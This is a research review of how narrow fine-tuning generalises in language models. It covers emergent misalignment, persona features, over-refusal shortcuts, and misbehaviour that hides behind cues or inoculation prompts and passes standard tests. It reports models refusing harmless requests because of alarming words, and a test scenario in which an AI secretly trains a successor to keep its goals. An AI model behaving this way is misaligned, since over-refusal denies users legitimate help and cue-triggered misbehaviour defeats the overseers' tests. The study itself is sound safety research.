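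None of these studies measured description length, so it remains open whether extractability is the reason. The closest substitute is the aligned model's accuracy on Askin and colleagues' artificial tasks, which is a poor measure of extractability. It is also unclear which description lengths to compare. The narrow rule may fail because it needs both a tendency to harm and a restriction to code, while the broad rule needs only the first. The failure isn't due to difficulty in extracting the narrow rule's condition, since a language model can presumably recognise a request for code with very little training.

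Researchers could test this idea directly by measuring how many bits a pretrained model needs to learn harmful replies on every topic, and how many it needs to learn harmful replies about code but good replies on everything else. If extractability controls breadth, the ratio of the second number to the first should rise and fall across OLMo3's checkpoints along with the misalignment that insecure code produces. Repeating the measurement with Adam and Muon would show whether the ratio also explains the difference between optimisers.

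## What changes inside a language model during fine-tuning

Researchers can compare a model's activations and weights before and after fine-tuning to study what happens inside it as it learns a feature. Description length doesn't show this. In theory, fine-tuning can both reuse pretrained features and learn missing ones, so researchers need experiments to find out what it does in language models.

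### Small changes to existing mechanisms

Early evidence suggested that fine-tuned models reuse what they learned in pretraining. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small transformers to count letters in a string, mostly the letter "a", then fine-tuned them to count "b". In the fine-tuning strings, "b" often occurred exactly once more than "a", so a model could keep counting "a" and add one. Models with little training in counting "b" seem to have done this. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons from such a model, it could count "a" again. They call the small added change a wrapper. The result depended on a low learning rate, since a higher one sometimes altered the underlying computation too.

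Abilities from pretraining also survived fine-tuning in models that wrote children's stories. After fine-tuning, 12% of one model's stories still had plot twists, and 30 steps of retraining on twists raised the share to 56%. A model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31% after the same retraining.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for reused mechanisms in a full-sized language model, Llama-7B. The model was given a list of objects in labelled boxes and had to say what was in one of the boxes. The researchers replaced activations with those from a different prompt and noted which replacements made the correct answer less likely. They found 72 attention heads, small units that move information between tokens, that together could do the task on their own as well as the whole model.

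Fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic raised its accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%. In the fine-tuned models, the same 72 attention heads still reached 72% to 73% on their own. Some of these heads fetch the object's name, and copying their outputs from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Fine-tuning had evidently improved an existing mechanism and also enlarged it. A new search in the fine-tuned models found 175 heads, but the added ones did the same jobs as the original 72.

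### A direction that gained a new use

Reasoning models often backtrack, which means they abandon one approach and try another, typically after writing "Wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies this behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B backtracks, but Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it was fine-tuned from, does not.

The researchers ran both models on the same reasoning texts, all written by the fine-tuned model. For each model, they averaged the activations at layer 10 shortly before each backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the average over all the texts. They then added the resulting vector $v$ to a model's activations $h$ while it wrote, a method called steering:

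$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

The base model's vector and the fine-tuned model's vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 would mean the same direction). Both made the fine-tuned model backtrack by about the same amount, but neither made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already encoded something that comes before backtracking, and fine-tuning gave it a new effect.

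It isn't clear what the direction represents. It doesn't directly make the word "wait" more likely, and it is active through much of the text, including places where no backtracking follows. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that trigger backtracking. They studied only one fine-tuned model. Random noise also made that model write "wait" somewhat more often, though less than the vector did.

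### When fine-tuning amounts to adding one vector

A similarly simple change can produce broad generalisation. In out-of-context reasoning, a fine-tuned model draws conclusions that no training example states. For example, a model trained only on the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities may be able to name the city. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) investigates what causes this in Gemma 3 12B.

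Researchers trained LoRA corrections in a single layer and examined what each correction added to the activations. Within a task, the added vectors lay almost entirely along one direction, even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They then trained a single vector directly, without LoRA, and it did as well as LoRA or better on the three kinds of task where LoRA generalised.

This may explain why narrow data can have broad effects. If the base model already represents caution and uses that representation in many situations, training only has to push the activations towards caution to change behaviour in all of them. In the model trained to choose safe options, the words closest to the learned direction included "cautious" and "lowering", but also "clarinet", which has no obvious connection to caution.

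Other results fit this explanation less well. If training found an existing concept, the vector for a codename should resemble the difference between the model's activations on the real name and on the codename. The learned vectors usually resembled that difference very little, and different seeds produced quite different vectors. Many directions can evidently produce the same behaviour, so finding one that works doesn't prove that the model reused a particular concept.

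The training method also mattered. When LoRA could change every layer, the model showed almost no out-of-context reasoning about the codenamed cities and functions, although the pretrained weights were the same. The effect of a constant vector can also depend on the input. In a task where the model had to take risks only when a trigger was present, one vector was enough to produce this behaviour, presumably because later layers responded to the trigger.

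### Persona features in GPT-4o

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations using only a few directions at a time from a large set. Researchers treat each direction as a possible feature and infer its meaning from the texts that activate it most.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used pretraining text to train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions on GPT-4o's activations. They measured each direction's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 directions whose activation rose most, and found that ten strongly affected misalignment.

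The most effective of the ten features, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. The researchers limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satire. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while a satire feature did increase factual errors.

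The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature rose substantially even when only 5% of the training examples were harmful, a level at which the tests found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment much as Evans does. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens characters from pretraining who would give such advice, along with those characters' other habits. They also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer. Because a score carries much less information than a written reply, they suspect that training drew on a representation the model already had.

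### Looking for the source in pretraining text

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same domain, to exclude changes due only to the topic. They then chose about 30 candidate features per model whose descriptions suggested a connection to misalignment.

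About a fifth of these features produced misalignment when the researchers steered with them. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, active on attempts to turn an assistant "evil", made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features that had also risen during fine-tuning had almost no effect.

To find where such features might come from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination, and first-person accounts of abuse. Sarcasm features were active on mocking text about many subjects. The models' pretraining data are not public, so the documents came from an open collection of similar material. The ranking shows what kind of text activates a feature, but it can't show that the feature came from such text.

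The researchers then tested whether this human-written text could cause misalignment. They paired selected documents with suitable prompts and cleaned up the formatting while keeping the content and tone. Fine-tuning on these pairs produced misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, in a run where 32% of answers were incoherent. They also had a language model write new prompts and replies based on the same documents. After fine-tuning on these synthetic pairs, Gemma 3 gave 10.4% misaligned and 9.6% incoherent answers, compared with 4.0% misaligned when the synthetic pairs came from random documents. The villainous content therefore contributed to the effect, but it had to be in a form that the model could learn as an assistant's reply.

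Other human-written data did cause broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both sets caused misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. The forum data were already in question-and-answer form, which may explain why the results differ from those for the web documents. The measures also differ. Vetter and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it was coherent, while one of Zhang and colleagues' scores can fall when an answer is merely confused.

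### The case for erosion

The upvoted answers are hard to explain with the persona account, because good chemistry answers don't suggest a malicious author. They fit better with a rival account, in which fine-tuning erodes earlier alignment training and the pretrained model's behaviour returns. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argued for the rival account by comparing three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the assistant made from it, and that assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code.

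The base model and the insecure-code model gave similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer about killing humans, while the assistant gave it a much lower one. Giordani then averaged the difference between the assistant's activations and the base model's to get an "alignment direction". Along this direction, the insecure-code model stayed close to the assistant in the early layers and moved back towards the base model in the deeper ones. Assistant training had also made changes on insecure code and on toxic conversations that shared a direction, so damage to one could affect the other.

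However, assistant training changes much more than safety. The "alignment direction" may also reflect how the model formats replies or follows instructions, so a model that drifts back along it isn't necessarily losing alignment.

Giordani also found that the gradients from insecure code point in a very different, sometimes opposite, direction from those for the same code paired with a request that explains its educational purpose. But he subtracted the mean from the gradients first, and if he used a common mean for both sets, their averages would point in opposite directions whatever the data. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a much smaller contrast in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen assistant. The first training step on either dataset favoured misaligned answers, and the step on insecure code did so only about 7% more.

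### Evidence that separates the accounts

Erosion of alignment training is probably not the whole explanation, because narrow harmful fine-tuning also misaligns models that never had such training. In the insecure-code experiments, base models became misaligned, at least on code-like questions. Wang and colleagues found the same in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to answer every request and had no safety training. It started with a misalignment score of 7%, from a few narrow problems, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version became. With reinforcement learning, a similar version of the reasoning model o3-mini became more misaligned than its safety-trained counterpart.

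These results rule out the loss of safety training as the only cause. That version of GPT-4o had still been trained to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning could have undone that training, but base models had never been trained as assistants at all.

Erosion also predicts that a misaligned model should answer much as its pretrained version does. Zhang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two, and in 10 of 12 comparisons on the larger question sets, one also scored significantly higher on harmlessness than the other. The test is imperfect because pretrained models don't reliably respond to a question by answering it.

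Controls that use good data are less informative. In the four models that Vetter and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on good advice produced almost no misaligned answers, so further training alone doesn't generally destroy alignment. But Giordani argues that insecure code specifically opposes alignment training. Good advice wouldn't do that, so the result doesn't rule out Giordani's explanation.

Harmful fine-tuning may misalign a model both by weakening its character as an assistant and by strengthening harmful personas. Vetter and colleagues found that it weakened features for refusal and for being an assistant while strengthening the harmful personas. Adding one of the weakened assistant features back to a Llama model cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. The two changes could also be the same shift described in two ways. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes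 that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to simulate characters in general, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested.

### Whether the feature was chosen because it was available

Even if persona features carry the misalignment, this doesn't show that fine-tuning relied on them because pretraining had made them easy to extract. Steering shows what a direction can do when researchers add it, but fine-tuning may have worked differently. In Vetter and colleagues' data, how much a feature rose during fine-tuning didn't predict how much misalignment it caused in steering. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that had induced the most misalignment didn't reliably restore alignment. Fine-tuning on the raw web documents raised the matching feature in 21 of 23 cases but didn't produce coherent misalignment.

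The search method also favours features that existed before fine-tuning. An autoencoder trained before the harmful fine-tuning can show which existing directions became stronger, but it has no direction for a feature that fine-tuning created. Crosscoders, which describe two models with one shared set of features, can in principle find new ones. But *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that standard versions tend to miss changes from narrow fine-tuning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which a crosscoder labels a feature as new although the base model already encoded it in another form.

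Nadaf avoided part of this problem by identifying the persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the Qwen assistant identical replies after a system prompt describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in its activations to define a small set of directions. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, at right angles and of length 1, then replacing each activation $h$ with

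$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

removes them. When he did this throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original assistant produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

This is much stronger evidence that existing directions matter, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn. The intervention may have prevented it from representing a bad adviser, in which case the experiment didn't test whether it would learn a narrow rule or a broad one. Removing the directions only after fine-tuning eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. The experiment also used a single model that had already been trained as an assistant, so it can't show that the directions came from pretraining.

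Many features are available before fine-tuning. A model presumably represents careless programmers and security teachers as well as villains. To show that availability explains which feature fine-tuning selects, an experiment would have to change how extractable a feature is while keeping the fine-tuning data fixed. Vetter and colleagues suggest doing this by adding or removing documents that match the feature during pretraining, but they couldn't afford the experiment.

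Jain and colleagues similarly varied how often their models counted "b" in pretraining, from 0.1% to 30% of the counting examples. Models that had rarely counted "b" generally did so correctly after fine-tuning only when the shortcut from "a" also worked. Models that had counted "b" more often learned to count it even when most of the fine-tuning examples fitted the shortcut, provided that some did not. However, raising the share of "b" examples lowered the share of "a" examples, so the extractability of both features may have changed. Counting letters is also very different from adopting a persona.

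## What follows for narrow safety fine-tuning

Developers already rely on small sets of examples to make models safer. Like other fine-tuning data, a set of refusals may fit both the rule the developer has in mind and several cruder ones. If a model tends to adopt whichever of these rules uses the feature that is easiest to extract, safety fine-tuning will teach that rule, whether or not the developer intended it.

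### Refusing alarming words

Suppose every request refused in the fine-tuning examples is both harmful and alarmingly worded, and every request answered is neither. Harmfulness is then the target feature, and alarming wording is the spurious one.

| Group | Request | Intended reply | Reply by wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | How do I kill a person? | refuse | refuse |
| Neither | How do I boil an egg? | answer | answer |
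| Target only | How can I get my aunt to sign over her savings without noticing? | refuse | answer |
| Spurious only | How do I kill a Python process? | answer | refuse |

A Python process is a running program, and "kill" is the usual word for stopping one. The training data contain only the first two groups, for which both rules give the same answer. In the diagonal-network model, if pretraining left the wording feature four times as strong as the harm feature, wording would end up with a weight of 0.8 and harm with 0.2. The network would refuse the Python question and help with the request about the aunt's savings.

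Harmless requests that contain alarming words are the counter-evidence. Wording is probably the easier feature to learn, since the word "kill" appears in the input, while harm depends on what the whole request would lead to. The Redwood project's contests also suggest this, at least for small models.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests such requests with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. With Meta's system prompt (standing instructions), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of 25 questions that placed violent words in a safe setting such as a video game, often while acknowledging that the setting was a game. This looks like the entailment puzzle again, in which a model encodes the relevant fact but still answers using the shortcut.

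Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning oversensitivity to particular words. But removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals to 14% with no change to its weights, so training can't be the whole cause. GPT-4 fully refused only 6%, and most of those were questions about the private details of fictional characters.

*Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B still refused the Python question as illegal or harmful. A version trained to describe the request before answering explained which command to use.

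### What the refusals look like

The wording of the refusals also affects the shortcut. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They kept the requests the same and varied the replies to the harmful ones. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest's safe prompts and on MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests.

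| Reply to harmful requests in training | Safe prompts answered | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Standard apology, then a reason | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 44% | 4% |
| Apology only | 48% | 2% |
| Apology in 15 different wordings, then a reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% |

One possible explanation is that a fixed opening turns the start of every reply into a yes-or-no decision that can be predicted from a single alarming word. Explaining what is wrong with counterfeiting money requires more information about the request. The thank-you row supports this explanation, because the thank-you opening contains no refusal but did nearly as much damage as the apology.

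To test the link to particular words, Kim and Kim added the apology only to replies to requests containing one chosen word, such as "shoot". The resulting model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, against 88% for a model trained on reasons alone, while its scores on three of the other four words hardly changed. The effect was less clear for the fourth word, "money". The share of harmless "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 36% when the apology was paired with "money", but it also fell to 42% when the apology was paired with any other word. Each score is based on 50 questions, so the six-point difference between 36% and 42% is three questions.

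There is little sign so far that relying less on alarming words also helps a model catch harmful requests in calm language, although it should. On four collections that include disguised harmful requests, Llama complied 20% of the time after training on reasons alone and 21% of the time when the training also included the apology.

Some of this behaviour is present before any safety fine-tuning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that starting the pretrained OLMo-3-7B's reply with "I'm sorry" led it to refuse safe requests, such as how to stop a Python process, as well as unsafe ones. Kim and Kim also saw a similar gap when they put their example replies in the prompt of a pretrained Llama without training it. The model answered 81% of safe prompts when the examples gave reasons alone and 52% when they included the apology. Pretraining seems to have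 already linked the apology to refusal, so fine-tuning only has to teach the model when to apologise.

### Matched counter-evidence

If over-refusal comes from a shortcut, harmless examples should reduce it to the extent that they contain the shortcut's feature. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* by removing the harm from harmful training requests. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally.

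The experiment started with a version of Llama 3 whose safety training others had removed. This model refused 4% of the cleaned-up requests. After fine-tuning on harmful requests alone, it refused every cleaned-up request, and with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset mixed in, it still refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% for loose rewrites that dropped many of the original details, so similarity to the harmful examples evidently mattered.

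Xue and colleagues then replaced the 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the harmful requests. Refusals of ordinary user questions fell from 57% to 21%, still above the 5% measured before any safety fine-tuning. On one collection of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, compared with 86% before fine-tuning. The 248 examples, which contradict the shortcut, reduced refusals of ordinary questions far more than the larger set, which is mostly unrelated to it, as one would expect from the two-feature experiments on counter-evidence.

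One of their results doesn't fit the story about alarming words. With the Alpaca data, the model refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems, which contain nothing alarming. The matched examples brought this down to 1%, although they weren't about mathematics either. The shortcut must have been something broader, perhaps a general resemblance to the refused requests in form or phrasing, and a developer who looked only for frightening vocabulary would have missed it. (The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which is crude but unlikely to produce a gap that large.)

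Neither group measured extractability. Their experiments show that safety training can make a model rely on a surface cue and that counter-evidence weakens this reliance, but they can't show that pretraining had made this cue the easiest to extract.

### Changing what pretraining says about AI

A developer who controls pretraining can try to change the starting point instead. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed in its coverage of AI. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. One model got the unfiltered text, and another got the text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got the full text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices.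 The AI systems behave well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly training a successor model to keep the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles about AI safety, but not the 1,503 drawn from textbooks. All four models then went through the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and later on pairs of better and worse replies. The table shows the share of misaligned choices. For the last column, the prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

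| Pretraining text | Article scenarios, before post-training | Textbook scenarios, before post-training | Article scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents showing good behavior had a large effect, which carried over to scenarios that no document had covered. The effect persisted through post-training and a further round of fine-tuning on coding and multiple-choice questions. The documents also lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

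The case that ordinary talk about AI makes models misaligned is weaker. Random choice would give 50%, so a score of 45% or 51% may mostly reflect the lack of a settled preference. Tice and colleagues found clearer evidence when they added the bad documents late. A model trained on those documents only in an extra stretch at the end chose the misaligned action 74% of the time before post-training.

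Timing also changed the result after post-training. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining ended up better than the unchanged model, at 21% against 34%, while those trained on the documents late ended up worse, at 42% to 43%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. That would fit with extractability, since a model can't easily learn to avoid something it barely represents. But this doesn't explain why late exposure had the opposite effect, and with only one pretraining run per condition, the random seed may account for some of the difference.

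The intervention did not protect against emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. All became broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining consistently did better than the others. The extra documents changed the models' default behavior, and that change lasted through ordinary post-training, but it didn't limit how broadly the models generalized from narrow harmful data.

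What the models learned from the documents may be fairly narrow. The textbook scenarios were new, but they were written by the same language model, used the same two-choice form, and were also based on writing about AI safety. Most scores on general personality traits barely changed. In a separate comparison, fiction with admirable AI characters worked much less well than documents about the kinds of choice being tested. Tice and colleagues think the fiction may have contained too little about AI behaviour per token, or that models of this size may have been unable to generalise from everyday plots to high-stakes decisions.

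### Showing the model the data early

Even when safety fine-tuning teaches the right rule, later fine-tuning by someone else may erase it. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model keeps a skill longer if the relevant data appeared in pretraining. They pretrained models on web text, trained them on a target dataset, then fine-tuned them on a different one. In one sequence, they trained the models on text about music, then fine-tuned them on chemistry.

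In the second stage, every model trained until it stopped improving. Mixing some of the music text into pretraining made almost no difference to how well the models predicted music after that stage. After the chemistry stage, the models with early exposure predicted music better, and more exposure helped more. A developer who compared the models before the chemistry stage would have seen no reason to prefer one over another.

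Those models had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a version in which every model saw the music data exactly once, divided between the first two stages. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the best score right after that stage, but putting part of it in pretraining gave the best score after the chemistry stage. Early exposure also gave better trade-offs in three other sequences of datasets, and the pattern was similar at 135 million and 1 billion parameters.

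The explanation uses a two-layer linear network. Some features matter in every stage, and others, called specialised features, vary only in the target data. As in the diagonal network, a feature's weights stay at zero if they start at zero in both layers.

Gradient descent learns strong features first, and weak ones may still be near zero when pretraining ends. If a specialised feature has strength $\beta$ in the target data and those data make up a share $\alpha$ of pretraining, its effective strength in pretraining is $\alpha\beta$. This is zero if pretraining includes no target data, but with $\beta = 30$ and a share of 1% it is 0.3, which is enough if the network learns features stronger than, say, 0.2. Including a small amount of target data in pretraining can therefore determine whether the feature exists when fine-tuning begins.

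A network without the specialised feature can fit the target data only by altering shared features, which the last stage then overwrites. If the network has the feature, it can use that instead, and the last stage doesn't change it because that stage's inputs don't vary in the feature's direction.

Both steps depend on strong assumptions. A feature can't be learned later if its weight is exactly zero. If the weight is tiny, the feature can still be learned, as in Boursier and Flammarion's experiments, though it may take a long time. In the theory, every feature also has its own path through both layers, which rules out the feature distortion that a shared head can cause.

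For safety training, this is more a promising analogy than a result, because Feng and colleagues measured how well models predicted music text and general instructions and did not test refusals or honesty. The closest evidence on behaviour is mixed. Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training, models made misaligned choices 9.3% of the time when well-behaved documents were spread through all of pretraining, and 9.4% of the time when a tenth as many were added at the very end, so starting early brought little visible benefit. If early exposure does make a learned rule last, it should preserve a bad shortcut as well as a good rule.

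### Intervening on the representation during fine-tuning

Developers who can't change the pretraining can try to make the unwanted feature unavailable, or unnecessary, while the model learns. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, researchers identify directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept and project them out during fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the examples some other way. In the two-feature picture, this removes the spurious feature without requiring more training data to provide evidence against it.

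The approach works only if the researcher knows which concept to remove and finds all of it. It can also remove too much. In Nadaf's experiment, for example, the model no longer learned even the narrow bad advice. That loss is acceptable when the training data are the problem, but less acceptable when a developer needs the model to learn the narrow skill.

Preventative steering works in the opposite direction. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a vector for the unwanted trait to the activations, so the weights don't have to change to produce the trait, and removes the vector afterwards. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested what else this changes by fine-tuning three Qwen and Llama models on data that encourage either sycophancy or hallucination (confidently making things up), with vectors of increasing strength.

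Steering against hallucination reduced hallucination much less than it reduced the success of harmful requests, which it did not target. At the highest strength, all three models still scored at least 70% on hallucination, but the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests fell from 61% to 22% in Llama and from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen. Much of this drop may come from undoing damage caused by the fine-tuning data, because without steering, 61% of the harmful requests succeeded on Llama after training on the hallucination data, compared with only 8% after training on the sycophancy data.

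Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects that differed between tests. In the larger Qwen, compliance fell from 67% to 61% on one set of harmful requests and rose from 42% to 59% on another. Each setting was run only once, so some of these changes may be noise. Even so, a direction that researchers label with one trait evidently affects refusal too, so it is risky to judge such an intervention only by its target trait.

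A cruder option is to train only the last few layers. Mukherjee and colleagues use a slope to measure the spread of unsafe answers, and in the larger Qwen model, training only those layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training every layer. The choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy, which spread to other domains nearly in full.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

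Most developers work with the data and the prompts, and the usual remedies for emergent misalignment also rely on these. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three such remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. All three made models look aligned, or nearly so, on the standard questions. The researchers then added cues from the training data to similar questions.

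| Model and training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good replies | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good replies | near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

In the first two rows, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. In the last row, it was a note that the user was preparing a class. The misaligned answers were not about code, so the misalignment was still broad once the cue triggered it.

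Diluting harmful data with normal data can leave a model misaligned only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained poison if they used fish and were otherwise normal. When 20% of the recipes used fish, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip, and none when asked the same about a road trip. The normal recipes are evidence against "always harm the user", but they contain no fish, so they aren't evidence against "harm the user when the sea comes up".

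The result for later safety training is much milder. A rate of 0.4% is above zero, but it is a large improvement and is consistent with the broad realignment that Askin and colleagues found. Prompts that explained the insecure code as teaching material also had little effect on GPT-4o, which gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the classroom cue.

Inoculation prompting is the remedy that depends on prompts. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model can attribute the behaviour to the instruction. The developer removes the instruction after training. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with 90 innocuous answers that match Hitler's biography, written in an unusual format and hidden among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. They also trained ten models with the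 added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no instruction at test time, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers.

With the instruction restored, nearly all the answers showed the persona. Many models also showed it when given "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. They had apparently tied the behaviour to the instruction's words rather than its meaning, much as an over-refusing model ties refusal to the word "kill". The effect varied a lot between seeds. A second inoculation instruction with different wording worked far better, with the persona returning only for near copies of it.

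The source of the training replies also matters. In another test, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written the false answers itself, 11.6% of its later answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers under prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training replies also reduced the problem but did not remove it.

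These experiments are small compared with a real training pipeline, and they don't include reinforcement learning. They also don't show that the remedies are useless, since misbehaviour that appears only when a cue is present is usually rarer than misbehaviour that appears in every context.

### What good results on familiar tests allow one to infer

Whether narrow safety training goes well or badly depends on what pretraining has made easy to learn. If pretraining has already tied many kinds of good conduct together, a few good examples can strengthen all of them at once, which would explain Askin and colleagues' result. If a surface cue fits the examples and is easier to extract, the model learns the cue instead. The two outcomes can look identical on a test that resembles the training data, because the test has the same gaps.

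Good results on familiar tests support a limited conclusion. If a model gives no misaligned answers to eight questions asked 100 times each, its true rate of misaligned answers on those questions is below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But these results provide very little evidence about prompts with a cue that none of the eight questions contains. If such a cue occurs in one real prompt in 1,000 and leads to a misaligned answer 20% of the time, the overall rate is 0.02%. A test of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from real use would have only about an 18% chance of including even one misaligned answer, while a service that handles a million prompts a day would produce about 200 of them daily.

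A developer can sometimes predict a model's behaviour in one domain from its behaviour in another. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for sycophancy in new models by fitting lines to data from other models, with a median $R^2$ of 0.94, though the predictions were less accurate for unsafe advice. The method requires measurements of both domains in other models, and every training example in those experiments showed the behaviour. Data that mixes in examples without the behaviour can make these predictions fail, as the fish recipes did, by making the behaviour depend on a cue that the second domain lacks.

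Better tests separate features that occurred together in the training data. Tests of refusal would use harmless requests with alarming words and harmful requests with calm ones. Tests of a model that may have seen bad data would use ordinary questions that share the format, topic or wording of that data. Developers who know their training data can write such tests with fairly little effort. Those who fine-tune someone else's model usually can't, and some cues are hard to guess even with full knowledge of the data. For example, a tester who knew the exact inoculation instruction would probably have tried close paraphrases of it long before trying its opposite.
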